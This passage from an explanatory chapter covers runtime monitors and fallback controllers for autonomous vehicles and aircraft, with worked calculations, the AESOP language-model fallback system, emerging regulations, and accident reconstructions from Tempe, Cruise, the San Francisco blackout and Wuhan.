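A proof about a learned controller holds only while its assumptions do, and emergencies often violate them. A runtime monitor checks a system in operation and signals when its inputs or behaviour leave the range the system was designed for. A simpler behaviour or controller, called a fallback, then takes over. This prevents harm only if the signal comes early enough and the fallback suits the situation.

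### How a monitor recognises unfamiliar input

One method is to train several networks on the same task, each from a different random start, and compare their outputs. The networks mostly agree in familiar scenes, but their outputs tend to spread out in unfamiliar ones, where nothing in the training data forced them to agree. If five networks estimate the distance to an object as 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 metres, the standard deviation is 1.4 metres. If the estimates are 15, 25, 40, 60 and 80 metres, it is about 24 metres, and a monitor raises an alarm.

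A monitor can also measure how far a scene is from anything in the system's past experience. A network converts each scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, stored the embeddings of scenes that a robot had handled reliably. In the simplest version of their method, the score of a new scene *e* is

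s(*e*) = −max over *i* of (*eᵢ* · *e*) / (|*eᵢ*| |*e*|)

where *eᵢ* is stored scene number *i*. The fraction is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and smaller when they differ. A scene whose closest match reaches 0.95 scores −0.95, while one whose closest match reaches only 0.60 scores −0.60, which is more unusual. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 95% of the stored scenes fall at or below it when the program compares each one with the others.

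An autonomous system can also compare its sensors with each other. If the radar detects something 40 metres ahead and the camera's object list shows an empty lane, at least one of them is wrong. The system can check measurements against physical limits too. A pedestrian who seems to move 5 metres in a tenth of a second would be running at 50 m/s, so the tracking software has probably mistaken one person for another. These checks need no record of normal scenes, but they miss any error that the sensors share, as when heavy spray hides the same car from the camera and the lidar.

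*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of the field, recommends monitoring the sensor data, its context, the flow of data, and the model's response time and outputs. Monitors should also work on several timescales, because warehouse lights can fail instantly, while the plants around a farm robot change slowly. One method in the review predicts a ship's next state and checks whether that state would be unfamiliar, which could give earlier warning.

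### Detection rates and false alarms

Sinha and colleagues tested several monitors on simulated driving scenes based on documented failures. The scenes included a stop sign pictured on a billboard and a truck carrying unlit traffic lights.

| Monitor | Unusual scenes detected | Normal scenes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of text descriptions, large model (Mistral) | 95% | 5% |
| Embeddings of text descriptions, small model (MPNet) | 69% | 5% |
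| Embeddings of camera images (CLIP) | 86% | 5% |
| The same, with stored scenes only from other routes | 99% | 57% |
| GPT-4V, reasoning step by step about the image | 89% | 10% |
| Older method based on the object detector (SCOD) | 40% | 6% |

The 95% result depends on perfect perception, because the text descriptions came from the simulator's own record of the objects present. The 57% false-alarm rate is probably closer to what a car would face on a new street. The stored scenes in that test came only from routes without unusual objects, and slight visual differences on the other routes triggered alarms.

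Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high for a car. If one scene in 10,000 is unusual, the best monitor in the table would raise about 500 false alarms for every correct one. An emergency stop after each alarm would probably cause more harm than it prevented, so an alarm has to trigger a milder response, such as slowing down or checking again.

Waiting for more evidence that a situation is unfamiliar reduces false alarms but delays true ones. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats detecting unfamiliar situations as a problem of detecting when the pattern changes in the car's errors at predicting where other road users will go. The paper measures a detector by its worst-case average delay and its average time between false alarms. It allows for two patterns of error in familiar traffic, so a change from one to the other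 need not count as an anomaly.

A simplified example shows what the delay buys. Suppose the prediction error averages 0.5 metres in familiar traffic and 1.5 metres in unfamiliar traffic, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in both. A standard test called CUSUM keeps a running total, adds 4 × (error − 1) at each step and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *b*. In unfamiliar traffic the total grows by about 2 per step. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average time between false alarms is at least e*ᵇ* steps. With ten steps a second, this gives:

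| Threshold *b* | Average time between false alarms | Approximate detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | at least 5.5 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 10 | at least 37 minutes | 0.5 seconds |
| 17.4 | at least 1,000 hours | 0.9 seconds |

An extra 0.7 seconds is worth accepting for so few false alarms if the traffic is only gradually becoming stranger. But if unfamiliar traffic raised the average error only to 0.7 metres, detection with the same 1,000-hour guarantee would take about 22 seconds. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) grades driving datasets in a similar way, treating detection as harder when the different levels of prediction error are closer together and vary more.

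Monitors of this kind also can't check a prediction of where a pedestrian will be in one second until that second has passed. A child who runs out half a second ahead of the car would reach its path before the monitor could make that check.

### Why confident errors get through

A network can misclassify a scene with high confidence. Five networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. For example, if none of the recordings shows an overturned lorry, all five might classify its flat roof as background.

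Measuring how far a scene is from past experience fails when a dangerous scene closely resembles a safe one. Sinha and colleagues give the example of an air taxi for which a flying bird is normal but a swarming flock is not, although the two descriptions are similar. They also describe an aircraft whose vision system confidently locates its landing pad while the building underneath is on fire. The estimated position would be correct, but landing there would be disastrous.

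Autonomous systems can also fail on familiar input. When NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 ran into stationary vehicles, its internal data contained the obstacle, but its planned speed was wrong. A monitor that checked only for unusual images would probably have accepted a parked car. Checking the plan against an independent distance measurement would be more likely to catch the error.

Some researchers train a monitor to recognise failures directly. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) applies this idea to object detectors that miss safety-critical objects. But such a monitor also depends on its training examples, and new kinds of misses may not resemble them.

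### Switching while the backup still works

Runtime assurance, also known as the Simplex architecture, can protect a system even if its learned controller is wrong with high confidence. The learned controller, which nobody has proved safe, runs the system in normal operation. Engineers add a much simpler backup, such as braking in a straight line, and prove that it works from a set of states *R*. A monitor checks whether the system is about to leave *R*, and if so, a switch gives control to the backup. The switch replaces the whole controller, unlike a safety filter, which corrects single actions.

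The switch has to act before the system reaches the edge of *R*. If the monitor runs every Δ seconds and the backup takes δ seconds to have an effect, the learned controller may continue only if

every state it could reach within Δ + δ seconds is in *R*

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and its backup controller brakes at 6 m/s². Braking from that speed takes 18.75 metres. But the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during those 0.3 seconds. The car then covers 4.6 metres, reaches 15.9 m/s and needs another 21.1 metres to stop. The threshold for switching to the backup must therefore be at least 25.7 metres from the obstacle. If it were set at 18.75 metres, the car could hit the obstacle at 33 km/h.

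Larger margins make the backup take over more often when nothing is wrong. On a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, a switch with large margins might hardly ever let the learned controller drive.

The backup must not fail for the same reason as the main system. If each fails once in 1,000 emergencies and the failures are independent, both fail in one emergency in a million. If a tenth of the main system's failures come from something that also disables the backup, such as a dirty camera that both rely on, both fail in one emergency in 10,000. Using different sensors for the backup's monitor therefore often helps more than improving the backup.

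As with a safety filter, the guarantee does not cover an emergency that begins outside *R*, such as when a child appears too close for the backup plan to stop the vehicle in time.

### Auto GCAS and Autoland

Fighter aircraft provide the best record for this kind of switch, although the system overrides a human pilot. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) for pilots who lose consciousness or do not notice that they are about to hit the ground. According to AFRL, the software uses GPS and a digital terrain database to scan the ground around the aircraft's current and projected position, and starts a recovery at the last instant. Asia Times adds that the pilot regains control once the aircraft reaches a safe altitude.

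AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, and they probably differ because one is more recent. AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground and claims the system can prevent 98% of these cases. Air Combat Command says that work by Mapes, an Air Force researcher, led to the system's approval, and that he estimated every dollar spent on it would save $65 worth of aircraft.

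The saves are good evidence that a late automatic takeover can work outside the laboratory. But they include only successes, so we can't use them to work out the failure rate or the number of needless recoveries. The task is also unusually well suited to a single backup, because the ground does not move and is mapped in advance, and the sky above is usually empty, whereas a car has no direction in which it can nearly always escape.

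Garmin's Autoland handles a longer emergency. King Air Magazine quotes an award citation describing it as the first certified autonomous system for landing an aircraft in an emergency without human intervention. It was first used in service on 20 December 2025, when a twin-engined King Air B200 lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers (Thurber, 2025). The aircraft landed safely at an airport near Denver.

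A simple physical limit seems to have triggered Autoland. The operator's chief executive said that the system activated itself after the cabin altitude, a measure of how thin the air inside is, exceeded safe levels (FLYING). The US Federal Aviation Administration said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control (ABC News, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*, 2025). Early reports suggested that the pilots were incapacitated, but the operator said that both remained conscious and capable throughout (Aviation A2Z, 2025).

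If the operator is right, the system detected a condition that can make pilots pass out, but the pilots had not passed out. The mistake would have been harmless because the fallback was a normal landing. A false alarm is much more dangerous when the fallback is an emergency stop in traffic. The record also consists of only one landing, and a system that fails half the time would still have a 50% chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Certification tests are better evidence of Autoland's reliability.

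Auto GCAS compares a flight path with a map, and Autoland's reported trigger compares a pressure reading with a limit, so neither system shows that a learned controller can recognise an emergency. Triggers like these are easy to check but cover only the dangers engineers have listed in advance.

### A language model that chooses the fallback

Sinha and colleagues built their detector as the first part of AESOP, a system meant for dangers that nobody has listed. When the detector raises an alarm, a large language model reads a text description of the scene and either dismisses the alarm or chooses a fallback from a list. In tests with a real drone, a keyboard on the ground triggered the detector, and the language model correctly let the drone land as planned. When another drone occupied the landing pad, the model chose a second pad. When both pads were occupied, it chose to have the drone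 hover in a holding zone.

The drone keeps moving while the language model produces its answer, so a fallback that was available at the time of the alarm could be out of reach when the answer arrives. AESOP's planner prevents this by calculating a path to the goal and a path to each fallback region. If *u* stands for the control commands and the language model may take up to *K* steps, all the fallback paths must satisfy

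*uⁱ*(*t*), …, *uⁱ*(*t* + *K*) = *uʲ*(*t*), …, *uʲ*(*t* + *K*) for all fallbacks *i* and *j*

The paths therefore begin with the same movements and separate only after the answer is due. When the alarm comes, the drone follows this shared part, which usually means slowing down.

Suppose a car's fallbacks are to stop in the lane or to turn into a lay-by 60 metres ahead, which it can enter at no more than 10 m/s. The car is travelling at 20 m/s and the language model needs 3.1 seconds to respond. At a constant speed, the car would travel 62 metres in that time and miss the lay-by. If it brakes at 4 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s and then holds that speed, it travels 43.5 metres and can still turn in, stop or carry on.

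In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP's drone always reached the fallback region that the language model had chosen. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the language model's delay reached it in 23% of cases, and one that looked for a fallback only after detecting danger did so in 15%. The comparison is strong evidence for planning around the delay, but it doesn't show whether the language model chose the right region.

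The researchers tested part of that judgement separately, on text descriptions of unusual air taxi flights. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, chose to intervene in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. GPT-3.5 did so in 82% and 28% respectively. If a detector caught 95% of dangerous scenes and the language model acted on 89% of those, the complete system would respond to about 85%, though this is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different tests. The air taxi test did not measure whether the model would pick the right fallback, which Sinha and colleagues list as a subject for further work.

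More accurate answers also took longer. Over the internet, GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds to reason through an answer and GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds, while the simulation had allowed 1.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 262 metres in 18.9 seconds. The guarantee no longer holds if an answer takes longer than *K* steps, and the researchers left open what the system should do then.

Later driving systems deal with the delay in different ways. SACA, which Zhao and colleagues tested on a track, prepares its answers before a predicted collision, but its language model was often still too slow. Waymo's fast component lets the car react before the slower vision-language model has interpreted the scene. Huang and colleagues' policy drives without its large model, so it avoids the delay but cannot query the model about an unfamiliar scene.

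A language model is most useful for unusual dangers that are still some distance away, such as a burning vehicle at the end of the street.

### Remote human assistance

A person in an office can help a driverless car interpret a police officer's gestures or find a way around a blocked road, but the car has to keep itself safe until that person responds. Public figures on response times are scarce, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a US bill that would set limits. Companies would have to run a 24-hour emergency hotline and respond within 30 seconds. They would also have two minutes to comply with a notice to keep their cars out of an emergency area.

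A car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres in 30 seconds. Remote help therefore comes after the choice between braking and swerving, usually once the car has stopped. The hotline standard covers only the first response, not the time it takes to move the car.

Requests can also arrive all at once. Suppose 20 remote assistants each need two minutes per car, so together they can handle 600 cars an hour. If a power cut disables the traffic lights and 300 cars need help at the same time, the last 20 wait 28 minutes. A company could hire enough people for an average day and still leave cars blocking the streets in a city-wide emergency, when ambulances most need to get through.

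A remote link can fail too, so the car needs its own brakes and fallback. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed changes to the US brake standard for vehicles without manual controls. The proposal would require onboard systems to control the braking, and a system that could only send commands from outside would not comply (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

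An opinion article in Streetsblog USA argues that remote assistants should also have defined powers, with a record of what they authorise and a quick way to withdraw that authority. This is sensible, because a remote assistant who sees the scene through the same faulty camera as the car may confirm the car's mistake. But strict limits could delay help in unforeseen situations, so the rules would need to allow exceptions.

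### What the rules require

An automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip must reach a minimal risk condition. The United Nations has written rules on this for driverless vehicles, but they are not yet in force. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted the regulation on 24 June 2026. A legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries in the underlying treaty six months to object. Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object, and it will not bind the countries that do.

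The UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is arguably more accurate because stopping a car may reduce the risk without minimising it.

The rules mostly require manufacturers to justify their own designs. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and monitor its performance on the road (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) quotes the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group as saying that the rules rely more on this approach than on strict pass-or-fail tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, amendments proposed in June to a companion regulation, which covers countries under a separate treaty, would have manufacturers describe how their systems respond to failures, for example through a fallback or duplicate equipment.

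This flexibility suits fallbacks because the best place to stop depends on the road, but it also leaves gaps. In April 2026, the standards body SAE pointed out that the draft required a report when a vehicle failed to reach the mitigated risk condition, but not when it reached that condition in an unsafe place. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the draft did not define an unsafe place to stop, or require a report if the vehicle came into conflict with other road users while stopping. Under that wording, a car that stopped on a railway crossing could count as a success, and regulators relying on the reports would underestimate how often fallbacks cause danger.

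The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving yet. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, describes plans for a list of "behavioral competencies" and objective tests to measure them in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* (Stillman). He wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. NHTSA scheduled its first request for public comments for October 2026 and hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

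That timetable is tight. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces a three-year research consortium to support the standards. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) dates the announcement to 30 July 2026, so the consortium's work would run past January 2029 unless it finished early. Meanwhile, NHTSA is updating its guidance on remote assistance, emergency responders and what a car does after a crash.

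Objective tests would make it easier to compare manufacturers than the UN approach does. But a car could do well on a test with a fixed layout by stopping quickly, even if it would choose a bad place to stop elsewhere. Varying the traffic, the failed component and the available stopping places would make the test harder to pass with a single fixed response.

### When stopping causes harm

Stopping is a natural fallback for a car because it keeps the car from running into anyone, though a stopped car can still be hit by other vehicles, trap its passengers near a fire or block an ambulance. Pulling over is not always safer. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while doing so. Aircraft and power grids have no equivalent of stopping.

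A better design has several fallbacks and chooses one based on what has failed. A car that loses one rear camera might finish its trip slowly. A car that can no longer see beside itself should not change lanes to reach the hard shoulder, but it may be able to continue in its lane to a safer place. A car that cannot see ahead at all probably has to stop at once.

Suppose a car develops a fault that weakens its sensors on a motorway with no hard shoulder. If it stops in its lane, it will wait 15 minutes for help, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious crash each minute, or about 15 in 10,000 in total. If it drives slowly to the next exit, the risk of an equally serious crash is 2 in 10,000, so driving on is much safer. If a worse fault raised the risk of driving on to 100 in 10,000, stopping would be safer.

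How quickly help arrives also affects this choice. If responders could move the car after one minute instead of 15, the risk of stopping would fall to 0.0001, half the risk of driving on with the minor fault. A fallback planner therefore needs a realistic estimate of how long help will take, including on days when hundreds of other cars need it.

AESOP leaves this comparison to the language model, and its guarantee assumes that designers have supplied regions where the robot can safely remain. A motorway without a shoulder may have no such region. The planner would then have to estimate the harm of each fallback and rank them, using less reliable information than the car had before the fault.

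## Accident investigations: what deployed systems did in emergencies

Investigators have published second-by-second reconstructions of two crashes in which automated cars hit pedestrians, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023. Both cars had rules for moments when ordinary driving had failed, and both would have done less harm by braking hard and then staying where they were. Later incidents in San Francisco, Wuhan and Austin, by contrast, mostly involved cars that stood still and got in the way.

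### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. A test operator was in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified the woman as the car approached.

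| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for her | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
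| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in good time. The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the type changed. After each change, it treated the woman as stationary, although she was walking steadily across the road. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane for long enough to build up a new history, it predicted that she would continue along that lane. Neither prediction placed her in the car's path. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

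The car could have stopped in time if the software had predicted her path correctly. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to develop. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. It covers that distance in 2.1 seconds at constant speed, so braking had to begin about 2.1 seconds before the car would otherwise have reached her. By then, the software had been tracking her for more than three seconds.

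The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take harder or more sudden braking than the limits allowed. The software then held back from braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to take over in a real emergency.

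The software did not alert the operator when the pause began. She had spent five of the previous six seconds looking down towards her phone, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

Another rule applied once the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the crash less severe.

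Based on its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. The table gives estimates of how fast it would have been going at the point of impact if it had started braking immediately.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| Actual crash | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits at the time) | 35 mph |
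| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s³ (Uber's later limit on build-up) | 23 mph |
| 9 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds | 14 mph |
| 9 m/s² with no delay | Stops just short |

The last two rows use the average braking that the Tempe police calculated for that car on that road. By this estimate, removing both the pause and the ban on braking just to make a crash less severe would have lowered the impact speed by only 4 mph. The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered more. Removing any of the three would also have given the woman slightly more time to leave the car's path.

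The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, using 20 versions of the woman's movement. The car missed her in 17 of them, because slowing down gave her time to get past, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the system might have done worse that night.

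The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. At the site, in the same lighting, a police officer driving slowly could see a person in similar clothes from 637 feet away. A car at 44 mph takes nearly ten seconds to cover that distance, so an attentive operator would have had much more warning than the software used.

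Uber removed the pause and made the car brake in an emergency even when braking could only make the crash less severe. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. Uber now left Volvo's emergency braking on as well. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided her. This result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the pause, but its cars were driving a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about 45 mph traffic.

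### San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, was crossing Market Street in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A woman was crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. Cruise (2024) publicly filed two reports it had commissioned, a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent and a review of the company's conduct by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent's analysis gives the following sequence, timed from the moment the Cruise car touched the woman.

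| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph while the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph in the lane to its right |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins braking and steering right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | It stops |
| +1.83 | It sets off again, dragging her |
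| +5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Exponent calculated that the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid hitting her. She landed at that moment, so a car that began to react only then could not have avoided her by braking. The Cruise car started braking half a second later and slowed by only about 0.5 mph before impact. Earlier braking might have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

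It is less clear that the collision was unavoidable before she landed. Exponent concludes that it may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. But by Exponent's own timings, the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the last moment when braking would have prevented the collision. The software had tracked her and the Nissan accurately, and their predicted paths had come to suggest that they would collide. However, the planner checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path, not what might happen if they hit each other.

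Slowing down for a crash in the next lane seems a reasonable precaution at 18 mph, even before it is clear where the person will land. Exponent's comparison with a human driver is more convincing. Exponent gives a typical reaction time of two to three seconds for an unexpected hazard at night, plus more than a second to brake, so most drivers would probably have hit her too.

After the collision, the car could have stayed safely where it was, but two errors caused it to move. Cruise's software ranked collisions by how likely they were to cause injury and used that ranking to determine what the car did next. It worked out where the car had been hit from the positions of nearby objects just before contact. The woman was lying on the road, and the lidar sensors that supplied these positions detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software classified the collision as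 a side impact. Its rule for this kind of side impact was to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

The pull-over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software determined that it still had to move. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car still.

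The software stopped the car because the left rear wheel was rotating differently from the other wheels, which it treated as a fault, and not because it had recognised a person underneath. It had briefly detected her legs but did not track them. Her body was resisting the car's motion, and this had set off the traction control two seconds before the software stopped the car. Interview notes quoted by Quinn Emanuel suggest that two remote assistants knew the car had moved after the impact, and that one could "see and hear bumps", but Quinn Emanuel could not interview them to confirm this.

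Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. Krisher (2023) reports that the updated cars would remain stationary in similar cases. Remaining stationary is a better rule for a collision with a person because it works even if the software gets the person's position wrong. But a stationary car may block the road, and in the next two incidents hundreds of cars did so at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

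On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and disabled many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars sometimes also requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road for a reply.

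More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes during the blackout, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's transport authority. At least three directly hindered emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and stalled cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. Waymo eventually suspended the service, and staff had to retrieve dozens of cars by hand.

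Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). If all 70 had been on duty and 1,500 requests had arrived at once, each taking one minute to answer, the last car would have waited about 21 minutes. Other cars would have sent requests while it waited, and a car could send another request at the next junction where the traffic lights were out.

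The shortage also affected people trying to get the cars moved. The city's emergency director told The Voice of San Francisco that her staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency responders 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes. A California law requiring companies to connect responders to a person within 30 seconds did not take effect until July 2026. A deputy fire chief told the city's supervisors that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled car, so even an immediate answer would not always have helped.

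The blackout also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so even a large remote staff might have struggled to connect to some cars. Some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others. A post from Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology law, suggests that clearing them could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

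Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the signals are out. It has also changed its emergency procedures and staffing. The software update addresses the cause of the backlog in a power cut, but it may be less useful after an earthquake, when signals, roads and mobile networks could all fail at once and a car might not receive accurate information about any of them.

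### Wuhan, March 2026

Robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service owned by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on main roads and elevated highways in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) reports that police began receiving calls at about 8:57 p.m. and gave "system failure" as their preliminary explanation. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some had stayed in their cars for nearly two hours.

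One Apollo Go passenger described a screen message saying that the driving system was behaving abnormally and that staff would arrive in about five minutes. Nobody had come after ten minutes, so he pressed the emergency button. An agent blamed a network fault and told him he could get out, which he did safely. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes this account and says that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or the corrections it had made by September.

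According to an unofficial explanation in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a fallback that stopped them where they were. The article also says that several vehicles behind them could not stop in time and hit them. The police reported no injuries.

If that explanation is right, the cars' sensors and brakes may have been working normally, and the cars could perhaps have continued slowly to an exit or a side street. Losing a network connection, unlike losing a sensor, can affect every car in a city at once and need not reduce any car's ability to detect the road. Unless a car relies on the network for basic driving, the better fallback is to find a safe place to stop without outside help.

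A draft Chinese national standard completed in June 2026 would require the automated system to control the car reasonably using its onboard equipment when communication is unstable or remote help fails. China also suspended new robotaxi authorisations for several months before resuming them in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Apollo Go cars returned to parts of suburban Wuhan in August. Because no cause has been published, outsiders cannot tell whether the cars could now handle the same failure.

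### Floods, smoke and blocked ambulances

Waymo has also recalled cars over flooded roads, and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has recalled cars that did not recognise smoke. Both hazards can be present without looking like obstacles. A flooded lane can look flat and empty, and even a car that detects the water may not be able to tell from the surface whether it is 5 or 50 centimetres deep. Smoke can hide the road from a camera while a radar detects nothing in the way. In most such cases the car can stop before the danger or turn round, so the main task is to recognise the hazard early enough.

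On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, according to KQED. In July, NHTSA warned about driverless cars interfering with emergency responders. The Austin car needs better detection if it did not recognise the ambulance. If it did but could not find a way to clear the road, it needs a better planner, perhaps one allowed to mount a kerb or cross a solid line at low speed.

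Many of the harm functions researchers have tested miss the harm in these cases because they score only collisions. A stationary car that delays an ambulance scores zero, even if the patient dies. Passive motion safety has the same weakness, because it counts any stopped robot as safe. A planner could account for blocking a responder, but it would have to estimate the harm to someone its sensors cannot detect.

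### How many of these were dilemmas?

The table sorts eight events by whether a safe option existed. It counts the Cruise collision and the dragging separately because the car had different options in each.

| Event | Safe option available | Type of case |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe crash | Yes, until about two seconds before impact | Unrecognised emergency |
| Cruise car hits the woman | None by braking once she had landed; probably braking earlier | No safe option at the end, after a possible missed one |
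| Cruise car drags the woman | Staying still | Unrecognised emergency, then the wrong fallback |
| San Francisco blackout | Crossing dark signals as four-way stops, or parking out of the way | Missed safe option |
| Wuhan stoppage | Probably driving to a safer place | Missed safe option, if the unofficial cause is right |
| Flooded roads | Usually stopping or turning round | Probably an unrecognised emergency |
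| Smoke | Usually stopping or turning round | Unrecognised emergency |
| Austin ambulance | Probably moving aside | Unclear |

Only the Cruise car's first collision can plausibly be described as a situation with no safe option, and only after the woman landed in the car's lane. The Tempe car came close to such a situation in its last second. Neither car had to choose between harming one person and harming another, and hard braking was the obvious way to reduce harm in both cases. A more sophisticated ranking of victims would not have helped in either case, or in the blackout, where cars were waiting for permission to do something they could often do safely.

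The cases are also weak evidence about how learned policies choose between harms, because in the best-documented ones engineers had written the decisive rules by hand. These rules include Uber's one-second pause, Cruise's response to a side impact and Waymo's requests for confirmation. Cruise used a deep-learning model to predict how other road users would move, but a fixed rule triggered the pull-over. Replacing such rules with a learned policy might avoid some mistakes, but it could also make mistakes harder to find. The NTSB could identify Uber's pause and ask the company to justify it because the pause was an explicit rule.

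### Which emergencies get investigated

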